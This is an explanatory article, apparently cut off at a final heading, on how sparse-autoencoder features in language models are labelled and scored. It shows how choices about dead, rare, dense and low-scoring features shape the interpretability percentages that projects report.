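# How interpretability summaries treat features that are dense, score poorly or cannot be labelled

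## How are a model's features labelled, and where does an interpretability percentage come from?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. It mainly studies large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. Since 2023, many researchers have worked with features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. Ideally, each feature matches one recognisable thing in the text, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. A single model can yield millions of features, too many for people to go through, so researchers have a second language model write a short label for each one. They then test whether the label predicts when the feature is active. Projects often summarise the results as a headline percentage, which is either the share of features that pass as interpretable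 or the average score of their labels. Choices at almost every step of this process affect the percentage.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and later layers compute their own numbers from these. In some layers, each number is the output of a single unit called a neuron. Studying the model by finding what makes each neuron respond mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic of a very small language model, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

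Superposition is the usual explanation for why individual neurons respond to mixtures of things. On this hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of possible activations. The directions have to overlap because there are more of them than neurons, but the overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. Superposition may not be the full explanation, though. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons still responded to mixtures of things.

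A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer vector f, with one entry per feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are vectors of learned constants. The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as well as it can:

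x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The rebuilt vector x̂ is therefore a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how active its feature is, plus a constant. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, using 8 billion activation vectors. Training minimises the average, over all those vectors, of

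‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that no feature represents. The second term is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, which penalises having many features on. Without some penalty or limit, a dictionary with more features than the layer has neurons could easily rebuild the activations, and its features need not mean anything in particular. Other designs limit the number of active features directly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features on, 32 in their case, and set the rest to zero.

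Two statistics describe how often features are active. L0 is the average number of a dictionary's features that are active on a token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, give 20 to 200 as the usual range. A feature's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active.

The densities of all the features in a dictionary add up to its L0, so a dictionary of 65,000 features with an L0 of 65 has an average density of one in a thousand. Individual densities vary widely. Most features in the study by Bricken and colleagues had densities between one in a thousand and one in a million, whereas a dense feature, by the usual cut-off, is active on more than 10% of tokens. One feature that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 500 features with a density of one in a thousand, so dense features can make up a much larger share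 of a dictionary's activity than of its features.

### The labelling pipeline

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the basic method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write an explanation of what a neuron responds to, then predict the neuron's activity from that explanation alone. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, adapted the method to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and published the whole pipeline as open-source code. Later studies such as *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reused this pipeline.

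To label features, Paulo and colleagues first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. The size of the sample limits which features can be labelled, because a feature with a density of one in a million will be active only about ten times. The kind of text matters too. In one large dictionary, 15% of the features never activated on this sample, but only 1% never activated on text closer to the SAE's training data.

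The pipeline next picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature is active. These can be the excerpts with the strongest activations or a sample from the feature's whole range. Sampling the whole range gives better labels on average, but Paulo and colleagues show that either choice can produce a poor label. One of their features responds to "buffer", but also to "buff" and "Buffy". The strongest examples contained only buffers and led to a label about things that separate or protect, which predicted the feature's activity with 74% accuracy. Examples from the whole range led to a broader label with 93% accuracy. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples did better. They gave a clear label that scored 89%, while the wider sample gave a confused label about prepositions and articles that scored 54%, hardly better than guessing. On most pass marks, whether the food feature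 counts as interpretable would therefore depend on how the examples were chosen.

The language model that writes a feature's label is called the explainer. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. It receives excerpts with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description of what the examples have in common. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Because each excerpt is only 32 tokens long, the researchers expected poor labels for features that depend on longer stretches of text.

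Finally, a scorer, also a language model, receives the label and new excerpts and predicts where the feature is active. The resulting explanation score measures how well the label predicts the feature's behaviour. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 excerpts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 that do not.

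### What the scores measure

Researchers use several kinds of test, and the score expected from blind guessing depends on the test. The last test in the table needs no label.

| Test | What the judge receives | What the judge predicts | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A label and a text | How strongly the feature activates on each token | A correlation of 0 |
| Detection | A label and several excerpts | Which excerpts activate the feature anywhere | 50%, if half of them do |
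| Fuzzing | A label and excerpts with some tokens highlighted | Whether the highlighted tokens are the active ones | 50%, if half are correctly highlighted |
| Intruder test | Five excerpts, four of which activate the feature | Which excerpt is the odd one out | 20% |

Simulation, the original method of Bills and colleagues, is the strictest test of a label and the most expensive to run. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection and fuzzing are at least five times cheaper. They are also less strict. Detection gives full credit to a label that identifies the right kind of passage, even if it is wrong about the exact token. Fuzzing can give a high score to a label that identifies the right kind of word but provides no useful information about the context.

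One feature in Paulo and colleagues' study responds to linking verbs such as "is" in certain sentences. Its label scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection, which is below chance. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 97% on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise an address but not predict which parts of it activate the feature. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation between detection and simulation was 0.44. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of the labels, at 0.69. The interpretability score a project reports therefore depends partly on which test it chose. Paulo and colleagues also propose a test that scores a label by the feature's effect on the model's output.

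A good label has to cover the text that activates a feature and exclude the rest. EleutherAI illustrates this with a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case but also includes a lot of text that doesn't activate the feature. The label "stop after don't" avoids that error but misses all the cases with "won't".

A low score on a label-based test can mean either that the feature follows no intelligible pattern or that the explainer failed to put the pattern into words. Paulo and Belrose therefore use an intruder test, which needs no label. A judge sees four excerpts that activate the feature and one that does not, and tries to pick the one that does not. On 56 features, the scores of a language model and those of human judges had a rank correlation of 0.85.

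### One label on five excerpts

The detection prompt that Paulo and colleagues give the scorer includes a worked example. The label is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", and five excerpts follow. The first mentions the tight end Rob Gronkowski, the second is about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, the third mentions a defensive end at a press event, the fourth is about which videos may carry advertisements, and the fifth names a tackle and a guard on the left side of the line. The correct answer is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, meaning that the feature is active on the first and last excerpts and inactive on the others, including the one that mentions a defensive end.

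A scorer that applied the first half of the label would mark every football position and answer 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, getting four of the five excerpts right with one false alarm. A scorer that applied the second half would mark only the tight end and answer 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, also getting four right but with one miss. Both score 80%. A label such as "positions on the attacking side" would have fitted all five excerpts, so the label in the demonstration is slightly wrong about the pattern but can still score fairly well.

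Fuzzing uses the same label but highlights words in the excerpt. In one excerpt about coaches of the offensive line, the highlighted words are "about" and "men". The correct answer is 0 because those words don't fit the label, even though the excerpt is about football.

This repeats until the scorer has classified all the test excerpts. If it identifies 80 of the 100 activating excerpts and rejects 95 of the 100 others, the feature's detection score is 87.5%.

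### From thousands of scores to one percentage

Researchers choose which features to score before they compute an average, and this choice can change the percentage they report. Bricken and colleagues excluded features that never activated on their sample or were active on fewer than one example in a million. As a hypothetical example, suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, 150 of them never activate, and 680 of the remaining 850 pass the test. The project can truthfully report that 80% of its features are interpretable if it excludes the 150 inactive ones, or 68% if it includes them.

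Most projects score only a sample of the eligible features, because scoring all of them is expensive. *SAEBench* (2025) tests 1,000 features per dictionary, drawn from those that activate at least once. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used 400, with 100 from each of four layers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench labelling test five times, with a new random sample each time, on a dictionary of 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 between runs, so 1,000 features are plenty for estimating the average over a dictionary. But a uniform draw gives a feature that is active on every third token the same weight as one that is active once in 100,000, whatever the sample size.

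The meaning of a label's score depends on the mix of test excerpts. SAEBench tests each label on 14 excerpts: ten random ones, the two with the strongest activations, and two sampled in proportion to activation strength. If none of the random excerpts happened to activate the feature, a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right about all ten and score 71%. Chanin's average of 0.839 is a little under half of the way from that 71% floor to a perfect score. On EleutherAI's balanced test, where the floor is 50%, the same 0.839 would be about two thirds of the way.

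The earlier labelling step also favours strong activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which follows the SAEBench procedure, gives the explainer 15 excerpts, ten of them with peak activations, and highlights only tokens whose activation exceeds 1% of the feature's maximum.

Bricken and colleagues reweighted their examples so that the test would reflect naturally occurring text. Nearly all the weight then fell on random text in which the features are inactive, so a label could score well by almost always predicting zero, while even a low rate of false positives severely lowered its score. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* similarly warns that average accuracy can mislead because features are inactive far more often than active.

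A label can't score well on a balanced test by always predicting that the feature is inactive, but it can score well despite being too broad. For example, a label that correctly classifies 95% of activating excerpts and 95% of non-activating ones scores 95%. But if the feature is active in one excerpt out of a thousand, only about one in fifty of the excerpts in ordinary text that fit the label will activate the feature.

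Reporting the share of features that are interpretable, rather than an average score, also requires a pass mark, and the share depends heavily on where that mark is set. In Paulo and Belrose's human results, average accuracy on the intruder test was 65%. One third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, which the researchers treated as uninterpretable. The same 56 features could therefore be reported as "65% accuracy", "a third of features are highly interpretable" or "six out of seven features are interpretable to some degree". A fourth option would be 78%, the accuracy when only the strongest activations were used.

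Such pass marks are conventions. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate features on a scale with a maximum of 14. They counted scores above 8 as "quite interpretable" and called that judgement very subjective.

The remaining decisions are about how to average the scores. Most projects take a plain mean, which counts every feature equally, but some report a median, which doesn't reflect how low the worst scores are. Projects also need a rule for failed tests. When the scorer predicted the same value for every token, no correlation could be calculated, and Bricken and colleagues recorded a zero. Dropping those features would have raised the average.

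### What can drop out

The unlabelled remainder is everything that this kind of summary does not explain. Part of it is reconstruction error, which no feature represents and no feature score can measure. The rest consists of features that are left out for different reasons.

Dead features never activate on the text examined, so the explainer has nothing to describe. Rare features activate too seldom to supply the 40 examples for the explainer and the 100 for the scorer. Dense features, which Karvonen and colleagues say tend to be less interpretable, leave few excerpts without activations to test a label against. If a feature were active on a random 10% of tokens, about 97% of 32-token excerpts would contain at least one activation. Low-scoring features usually stay in the calculation, but the summary doesn't show which ones they are or how often they are active, and high scores from other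 features offset theirs in an average.

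## What have large labelling projects reported, and which features did they leave out?

OpenAI's 2023 neuron study scored every neuron it tried to explain. Later projects usually work with dictionaries of thousands or millions of features and score between a hundred and a few thousand of them. Most also exclude features that never or rarely activate. Their main percentages therefore cover only features that were active often enough to test, and each project sets its own threshold for that.

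### From every neuron to a sample of features

Bills and colleagues labelled and scored all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Their best-known result was that more than 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8 on the simulation test, where a perfect score is 1. They acknowledged that most of their explanations scored poorly, and because they had excluded no neurons beforehand, readers could work out the share that scored below 0.8.

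Bricken and colleagues moved from neurons to features later that year. They published 90 dictionaries for their small model but analysed one in detail, which had 4,096 features. They argued that its typical feature is interpretable, and much more so than the typical neuron. In one of their tests, a language model read a feature's label and judged whether the feature makes a given next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%.

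The rarely active features that they excluded form a cluster they call "ultralow density". They also left this cluster out when they traced how broad features split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries. But they put every feature online in a browser that readers can sort at random, so readers can still inspect the omitted ones. They also tried to prevent dead features during training by periodically resetting features that had stopped activating and pointing them at activations that the dictionary reconstructed poorly.

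Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three much larger dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They counted a feature as dead if it did not activate in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, 2% of the features were dead in the dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the dictionary of 4 million and 65% in the dictionary of 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live features, only about 11 times as many as the smallest, although it was 32 times the size.

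Templeton and colleagues chose their first four example features, including the well-known one for the Golden Gate Bridge, because their meanings are straightforward. They warned that these four are not representative of the rest, and they assessed randomly drawn features separately.

### Dead on which text?

A test on 10 million tokens can easily miss rare features. If a feature activates on one token in 10 million, and its activations are spread out at random, it has about a 37% chance of not activating anywhere in the sample. Features that rare are quite plausible in a dictionary of 34 million. On average, fewer than 300 of the dictionary's features were active on each token, so live features averaged no more than about 260 activations each over the sample. Densities vary widely, so many features must have had far fewer.

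EleutherAI's counts show how much the result depends on the text. Paulo and colleagues counted activations over a sample of 10 million tokens, using a dictionary with about 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They then varied the text and how much of it the model read at a time. RedPajama, in the table, is a collection of web text. The Pile is an older mixed collection that is closer to the dictionary's training data.

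| Dictionary | Text | Tokens per stretch | Active no more than 200 times | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features | RedPajama | 256 | about 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 features | RedPajama | 1,024 | not given | 5% |
| 131,000 features | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 features | RedPajama | 256 | about 10% | not given |

The 15% in the first row, nearly 20,000 features, is part of the 30%. Changing the text reduced the number of silent features to about 1,300 without any change to the dictionary, so most of the "dead" features in that row could activate but the sample had missed them. Two thirds of the silent features activated when the model read longer stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionary. Presumably some of them respond to things that only appear late in a document or depend on much earlier text.

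The last row suggests that rare features become more common as dictionaries grow. Paulo and colleagues think the larger dictionary has learned more features that are specific to its training data.

Their method needs 140 excerpts per feature, so 200 activations is close to its practical limit, though they don't present that number as a required minimum. A feature that activates several times in the same excerpt needs more activations to supply 140 excerpts. Something like 30% of the larger dictionary would therefore be hard to put through the full procedure on the web sample.

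Cost also affected which features they scored. They released labels for whole dictionaries, the largest with 262,000 features, but compared their methods on a little over 500 features. They estimated that testing a million labels by detection with the same family of model would cost nearly $6,000, about 30 times as much as writing them.

### Filters in current practice

*SAEBench* removes dead features before it draws its sample and applies a less visible filter later. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) used the SAEBench procedure on several collections of dictionaries, including Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 3 models. They wanted to know which features switch off when a noun gains an adjective, as when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel", and whether those features have worse labels than those that stay on.

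Some features activate only in the excerpts that supply their strongest activations, so no excerpts are left to serve as the procedure's other activating examples. Bolik and colleagues discarded these features and kept spare candidates so that they could still score 100 features per group. This filter is reasonable, because a label shouldn't be tested on the examples that produced it. But they report average scores for the remaining features without saying how many they discarded, so a reader can't tell whether 100 features came from 101 candidates or 200.

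#### A protein model with two pass marks

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, are much more explicit about their filters. Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts the shapes of proteins, with amino acids, called residues, taking the place of tokens. The dictionary they studied has 2,048 features, and 256 of them are on at each residue. The average density is therefore 12.5%, which is above the usual cut-off for a dense feature, so they counted a feature as firing only when it reached 60% of its maximum.

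They drew 150 features from between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. They then removed features that were active almost everywhere (density above 0.85) and features that fired in fewer than ten proteins. They ran the intruder test on the remaining 141.

Jedryszek and Crook set the pass mark at 50% accuracy, where guessing would score 20%. Seventeen features (12%) passed. Their code also records whether each feature's accuracy is significantly better than guessing at the 5% level, and 61 features (43%) meet that looser standard. They use the 50% mark throughout and call it deliberately conservative.

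Neither percentage is an estimate for the whole dictionary, because the researchers chose the frequency band after seeing earlier results. They were testing whether features that reappear in separately trained dictionaries are easier to interpret. Their first comparison found no difference, which they attributed to having sampled mostly high-frequency features, almost none of which were clearly interpretable. A broader sample did show a link, though partly because of features for single amino acids. They then moved to the lower-frequency band, where a different measure had already shown the effect, and they tell readers to interpret the results with that in mind. A random sample from the full dictionary would probably have given less than 12%.

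The pass rate rises with further selection. Nine of the 17 features that reappeared most reliably in other dictionaries passed (53%), as did 14 of the 25 that fired mostly on a single kind of amino acid (56%). Jedryszek and Crook offer these filters as ways to save money on testing, which is a good use for them. But the pass rate reported for the same 141 features could be 12%, 43%, 53% or 56%, depending on the pass mark and the denominator.

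#### An average that improves when features are removed

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a dictionary in which every feature is either on or off. They compared it with several kinds of SAE on Meta's small open Llama 3.2 models. Each feature's score was the share of new examples that a language model judged to fit the feature's label. The average included only features that had ranked among the ten strongest on a token more than eight times.

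That entry rule alone has large effects. In layer 9 of the smaller model, a gated SAE, which treats features below a cut-off as off, had the best average score at 0.596, but only 100 of its 8,192 features had qualified.

The next table gives the results for layer 11, where each dictionary again has 8,192 features. The final column is calculated from the other three and does not appear in the paper.

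| Design | Features that qualified | Scored above zero | Average, all that qualified | Average, zeros removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary autoencoder | 5,464 | 4,140 | 0.382 | 0.504 |
| TopK SAE | 3,417 | 2,684 | 0.452 | 0.575 |
| Gated SAE | 1,226 | 1,026 | 0.557 | 0.666 |

The binary autoencoder has the most features and the lowest average score of the three. Cho and colleagues note that removing some low-scoring features makes its average the highest, and they show that keeping only the top 3,500 raises it to 0.574. The 1,964 features they dropped include all 1,324 that scored zero. The other 640 must have averaged about 0.12, or roughly one accepted example in eight.

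They did not trim the other designs, though, so the comparison is unfair. Removing only the features that scored zero would raise the TopK SAE's score to 0.575 and the gated SAE's to 0.666, and the binary autoencoder would no longer be ahead. The binary autoencoder does have many more features that score above zero, and that result doesn't depend on trimming. The trimmed results also contain an error, since they list 6,805 interpretable features for the larger Llama model when only 5,700 features were kept.

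### The projects side by side

| Project | Features in the dictionary | Number scored | Left out | Pass mark | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues (2023) | 307,200 neurons | All | None | 0.8 | More than 1,000 neurons pass |
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | 4,096 | A sample, for the human ratings | Dead features, and those active on fewer than one example in a million | Above 8 out of 14 | The typical feature is interpretable |
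| Templeton and colleagues (2024) | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | A random sample | Dead features: 2%, 35% and 65% | None for the dictionary as a whole | Interpretable features exist in a large commercial model |
| Paulo and colleagues (2024) | 131,000 per layer in the larger Gemma dictionary | A little over 500 | Features that depend on long stretches of text | None | Features score well above neurons |
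| *SAEBench* (2025) | 4,000 to 65,000 in its own dictionaries | 1,000 per dictionary | Dead features | None | Average accuracy |
| Bolik and colleagues (2026) | 16,000 in the main example | Up to 100 per group and layer | Features active only in their strongest examples | None | Features that switch off score slightly lower |
| Jedryszek and Crook (2026) | 2,048 | 141 | Features outside the frequency band, and nine more by the density screen | 50% accuracy, or better than chance | 12%, or 43% |
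| Cho and colleagues (2026), layer 11 | 8,192 | 5,464 | Features seldom among the ten strongest, then all but the best 3,500 | None | 0.382, or 0.574 after trimming |

The results in the last column can't be ranked against each other because they come from different tests run on different sets of features.

### What each exclusion hides

**Dead features** do not activate on the sampled text, so leaving them out loses no information about how the model processed that text. They are usually excluded as defects of the dictionary. *SAEBench* classes them as wasted capacity, and Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce their number. That seems right for features that never activate on any text, but the EleutherAI counts show how hard it is to identify them.

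Dead features can also distort a comparison between dictionaries without appearing in it. The SAEBench team first found that the standard ReLU design suffered little from feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might stay off for "short" because another feature already covers that word. After the team improved the training, the same design had the most absorption of all. The team now believes the earlier result came from a high share of dead features.

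Researchers don't agree on what makes a feature alive. In a separate analysis of 21 layers, Jedryszek and Crook counted a feature as alive if the direction that switches it on and the direction it adds to the rebuilt activations were at least slightly aligned. This test depends on the dictionary's weights, not on how often the feature fires. It left 12,204 features, which is 28% of the total if every layer's dictionary has 2,048 features, as layer 20's does.

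**Rare features** go unlabelled because they have too few examples. Cho and colleagues require more than eight tokens, Jedryszek and Crook ten proteins, and EleutherAI about 140 excerpts. These minimums reflect the method and the sample, and falling below them is little evidence of whether a feature matters. A feature that activates on one token in a million still activates about a thousand times per billion tokens, possibly in the unusual situations that the sample didn't contain.

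The protein study shows how specific an uncommon feature can be. One feature picks out a histidine, a kind of amino acid, in a short sequence found in enzymes called kinases. The sequence occurs 23 times in a collection of 196,175 residues, and the feature fired on the histidine in nine of them. In the proteins that contain the sequence, it fired on no other residue. The feature passed the intruder test, but the filter that keeps only features that reappear in other dictionaries would have removed it. That filter would have removed four of the five features that the researchers linked to working parts of proteins.

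**Low-scoring features** are active but unexplained, so of the three groups they are the hardest to justify leaving out. Researchers' reasons also differ most for this group. Cho and colleagues say that their low-scoring features are complex and hard to put into words, and even treat them as evidence that their method extracts more from the model. Some of these features may be complex, but a low score alone doesn't show it. Paulo and colleagues argue, more practically, that scoring is now cheap enough for users to filter out bad labels. Removing a bad label does no harm as long as the feature stays in the count, but if the feature is dropped too, the average score rises even though nobody understands the model any better.

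A strict pass mark can have a similar effect. One feature in the protein study scored 42% on the intruder test, below the 50% mark, but it would have passed under the looser standard. Its label linked it to sites where proteins bind zinc, and Jedryszek and Crook confirmed this link using a database of known sites.

Published collections can also include low-scoring labels that look much like the rest. EleutherAI released its labels with Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse the features of many dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature labelled "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing gives about 0.5. Another, for feminine pronouns and nouns, scored 0.95 and 0.88. The second label is clearly more trustworthy, but without the scores a reader could easily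 take the first for a broad category and count its feature as explained.

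## Why do some features get no good label?

A low explanation score shows that a label failed to predict when its feature is active, but not why. The feature may have no coherent pattern. The explainer may have overlooked the pattern, or the pattern may depend on more text than the explainer saw. Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by the text that activates them. And a dictionary sometimes divides one concept among several features in a way that no sensible label would match. These problems have different remedies. For example, a better prompt may help the explainer find a pattern it missed, but it can't help with a feature that has no pattern.

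### What three experts concluded about one dictionary

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these causes by involving people in the process again. They took a dictionary of 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B and gathered 20 activating excerpts for each feature, across its whole range of activation strengths. Each feature also had labels from three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Every label had a detection score, a fuzzing score and an embedding score, which compares the label's meaning with that of the excerpts.

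Three interpretability researchers then each spent about two hours working through the dictionary separately. They first looked for pairs of similar features that split a concept arbitrarily. For the remaining features, they judged whether the labels matched the excerpts and, if not, what had gone wrong. Software extended their judgements to the features they had no time to inspect, so every feature fell into one of five categories.

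| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels match the pattern in the excerpts | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| Noisy activation | The excerpts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
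| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary | 57 | 18 | 42 |

On these figures, the explainers were at fault for only 5% to 9% of the features. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the dictionary, and that retraining it would help more than improving the explainers' prompts.

They also tested whether scores alone could sort the features. They built a reference set of 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers each categorised these again, and the researcher chose the final categories after reading the model's reasons. A rule based only on score thresholds identified 10% of the incoherent features in this set and misclassified 58% of them as well-explained. The experts identified between 67% and 87% of the incoherent features.

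The rule performed badly, but it was also lenient. It passed features with an average score above 0.35, although guessing gives 0.5 on each of the three scores. A stricter threshold might have caught more of the incoherent features, but it would also have failed more good labels. Two of the experts largely ignored the scores, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement because of them.

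The percentages for the whole dictionary are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Each expert placed only 85 to 106 features in a final category by hand, and a classifier handled the other 16,000 or so. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with the reference set by macro-F1, an average over the five categories in which 1 is perfect. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. This comparison puts the classifier at a disadvantage, because the software was designed to send the experts many ambiguous features. Even so, Expert 2's total of 1,187 features with missed syntax is based on only six that the expert labelled by hand.

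The share of incoherent features also depends heavily on the classifier. The experts judged only 18% to 24% of the features they categorised by hand to be noisy, about half the 43% to 46% reported for the whole dictionary. The hand-labelled features are not a random sample, so the lower figure isn't a better estimate, but the higher one is largely the classifier's extrapolation. The three experts' totals agree closely, which is somewhat reassuring, although all three saw the same excerpts and labels and could have missed the same patterns.

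For one feature, the explainers converged on the idea of something missing, but Expert 2 found few matches in the excerpts and marked the labels as inadequate. On a second look, the expert noticed that the excerpts expressed absence in other words, such as "citation omitted", and moved the feature to the well-explained group. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their noisy category may also contain features that respond to several distinct patterns, and features best described by their effect on the model's output.

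### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. One word is enough to describe this effect, but the text that activates the feature has no simple description, because the feature becomes active wherever such a word is likely to come next. A label would have to approximate much of the model's own computation to predict those places from the text. The feature's detection score was only 0.6.

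They call this kind of feature an output feature and propose a separate test for it, intervention scoring. They take passages in which the feature activates and cut each one off at the first token where it does. The explainer sees which next tokens become more likely when the researchers artificially strengthen the feature, and it writes a label for that effect. The model then continues 30 other passages by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. Finally, a scorer reads the continuations and estimates how probable the label is as a description of what the researchers amplified. The score is

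S(I, z; π) = E_{x∼π} [ E_{i∼G_I(x)} log p(z | i) − E_{g∼G(x)} log p(z | g) ]

I is the intervention, z is the label, and x is a passage drawn from the collection π. G_I(x) is the set of continuations with the feature strengthened, and G(x) is the set of normal ones. E is an average, and p is the probability the scorer assigns to the label, given a continuation. For example, if strengthening a feature raised that probability from 1% to 8% on every passage, the score would be log 8, or about 2.1.

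A strong enough push makes almost any feature easy to describe, since the model just repeats the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, which they define as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities:

σ(I; π) = E_{x∼π} [ D_KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_I(· | x) ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, p is now the model's own prediction without the intervention, and p_I is its prediction with the intervention.

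At layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose activating text was hard to describe had effects that were, on average, a little easier to describe. Many features that a standard pipeline would leave unexplained had a describable effect. In two basic checks of the intervention test, real features scored higher than random directions, and a feature's own label scored higher than one taken from another feature.

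This is good evidence that some low scores reflect the method rather than the feature, but it doesn't show how many. The correlation is slight, and it nearly disappears in early layers, where all intervention scores are low. It also nearly disappears in the last layer, which Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain. They excluded features that activated fewer than 200 times in their sample, so the result doesn't cover rare features.

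Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two kinds of label for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. They wrote an input label from the text that activates each feature and an output label from the tokens that its direction promotes, which can be found with a single matrix multiplication. The two labels had much the same meaning for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for another 23% the two described different parts of a combined meaning. The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear relation.

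One feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Neither description is much use alone, but together they suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Labels based on input predicted activations better than labels based on output did, but were worse at predicting effects, often by wide margins. Explainers that used both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

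A feature can also respond to a clear input without usefully changing the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature that responds strongly to the word "primary". Strengthening it did nothing useful, and strengthening it a lot only made the model repeat "school". This feature would score highly on a test of inputs and the reputation feature might fail, although the reputation feature has the clearer influence on what the model writes.

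### Patterns that are longer than the excerpt

The usual 32-token excerpts are too short to show that a passage comes late in a contract or that a conversation has turned hostile. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.70 with 64-token excerpts. The longer excerpts may have helped the few features that needed them while giving the explainer more irrelevant text for all the others, and a median can't separate those two effects.

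More recent work has changed the dictionary as well as the excerpts used for labelling. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale and uses contexts of 1,024 tokens in its labelling pipeline. Fast features respond to particular strings, such as a phrase from a patent citation or an SQL command, while slow features follow the broader subject of the text. The published examples of both kinds have explanation scores above 0.85, but they were selected and their scores are not averages.

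*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trains a dictionary to reconstruct the model's average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. A language model rated the resulting features as more complete descriptions of a turn's high-level characteristics than features computed token by token.

Both results suggest that models represent broad properties of a text and that explainers can label them, given suitable features and enough context. In an ordinary dictionary, such a property might appear as a feature that activates on unrelated words in short, unrelated excerpts, so people reading those excerpts would reasonably call the feature noise.

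### Would a better explainer label everything?

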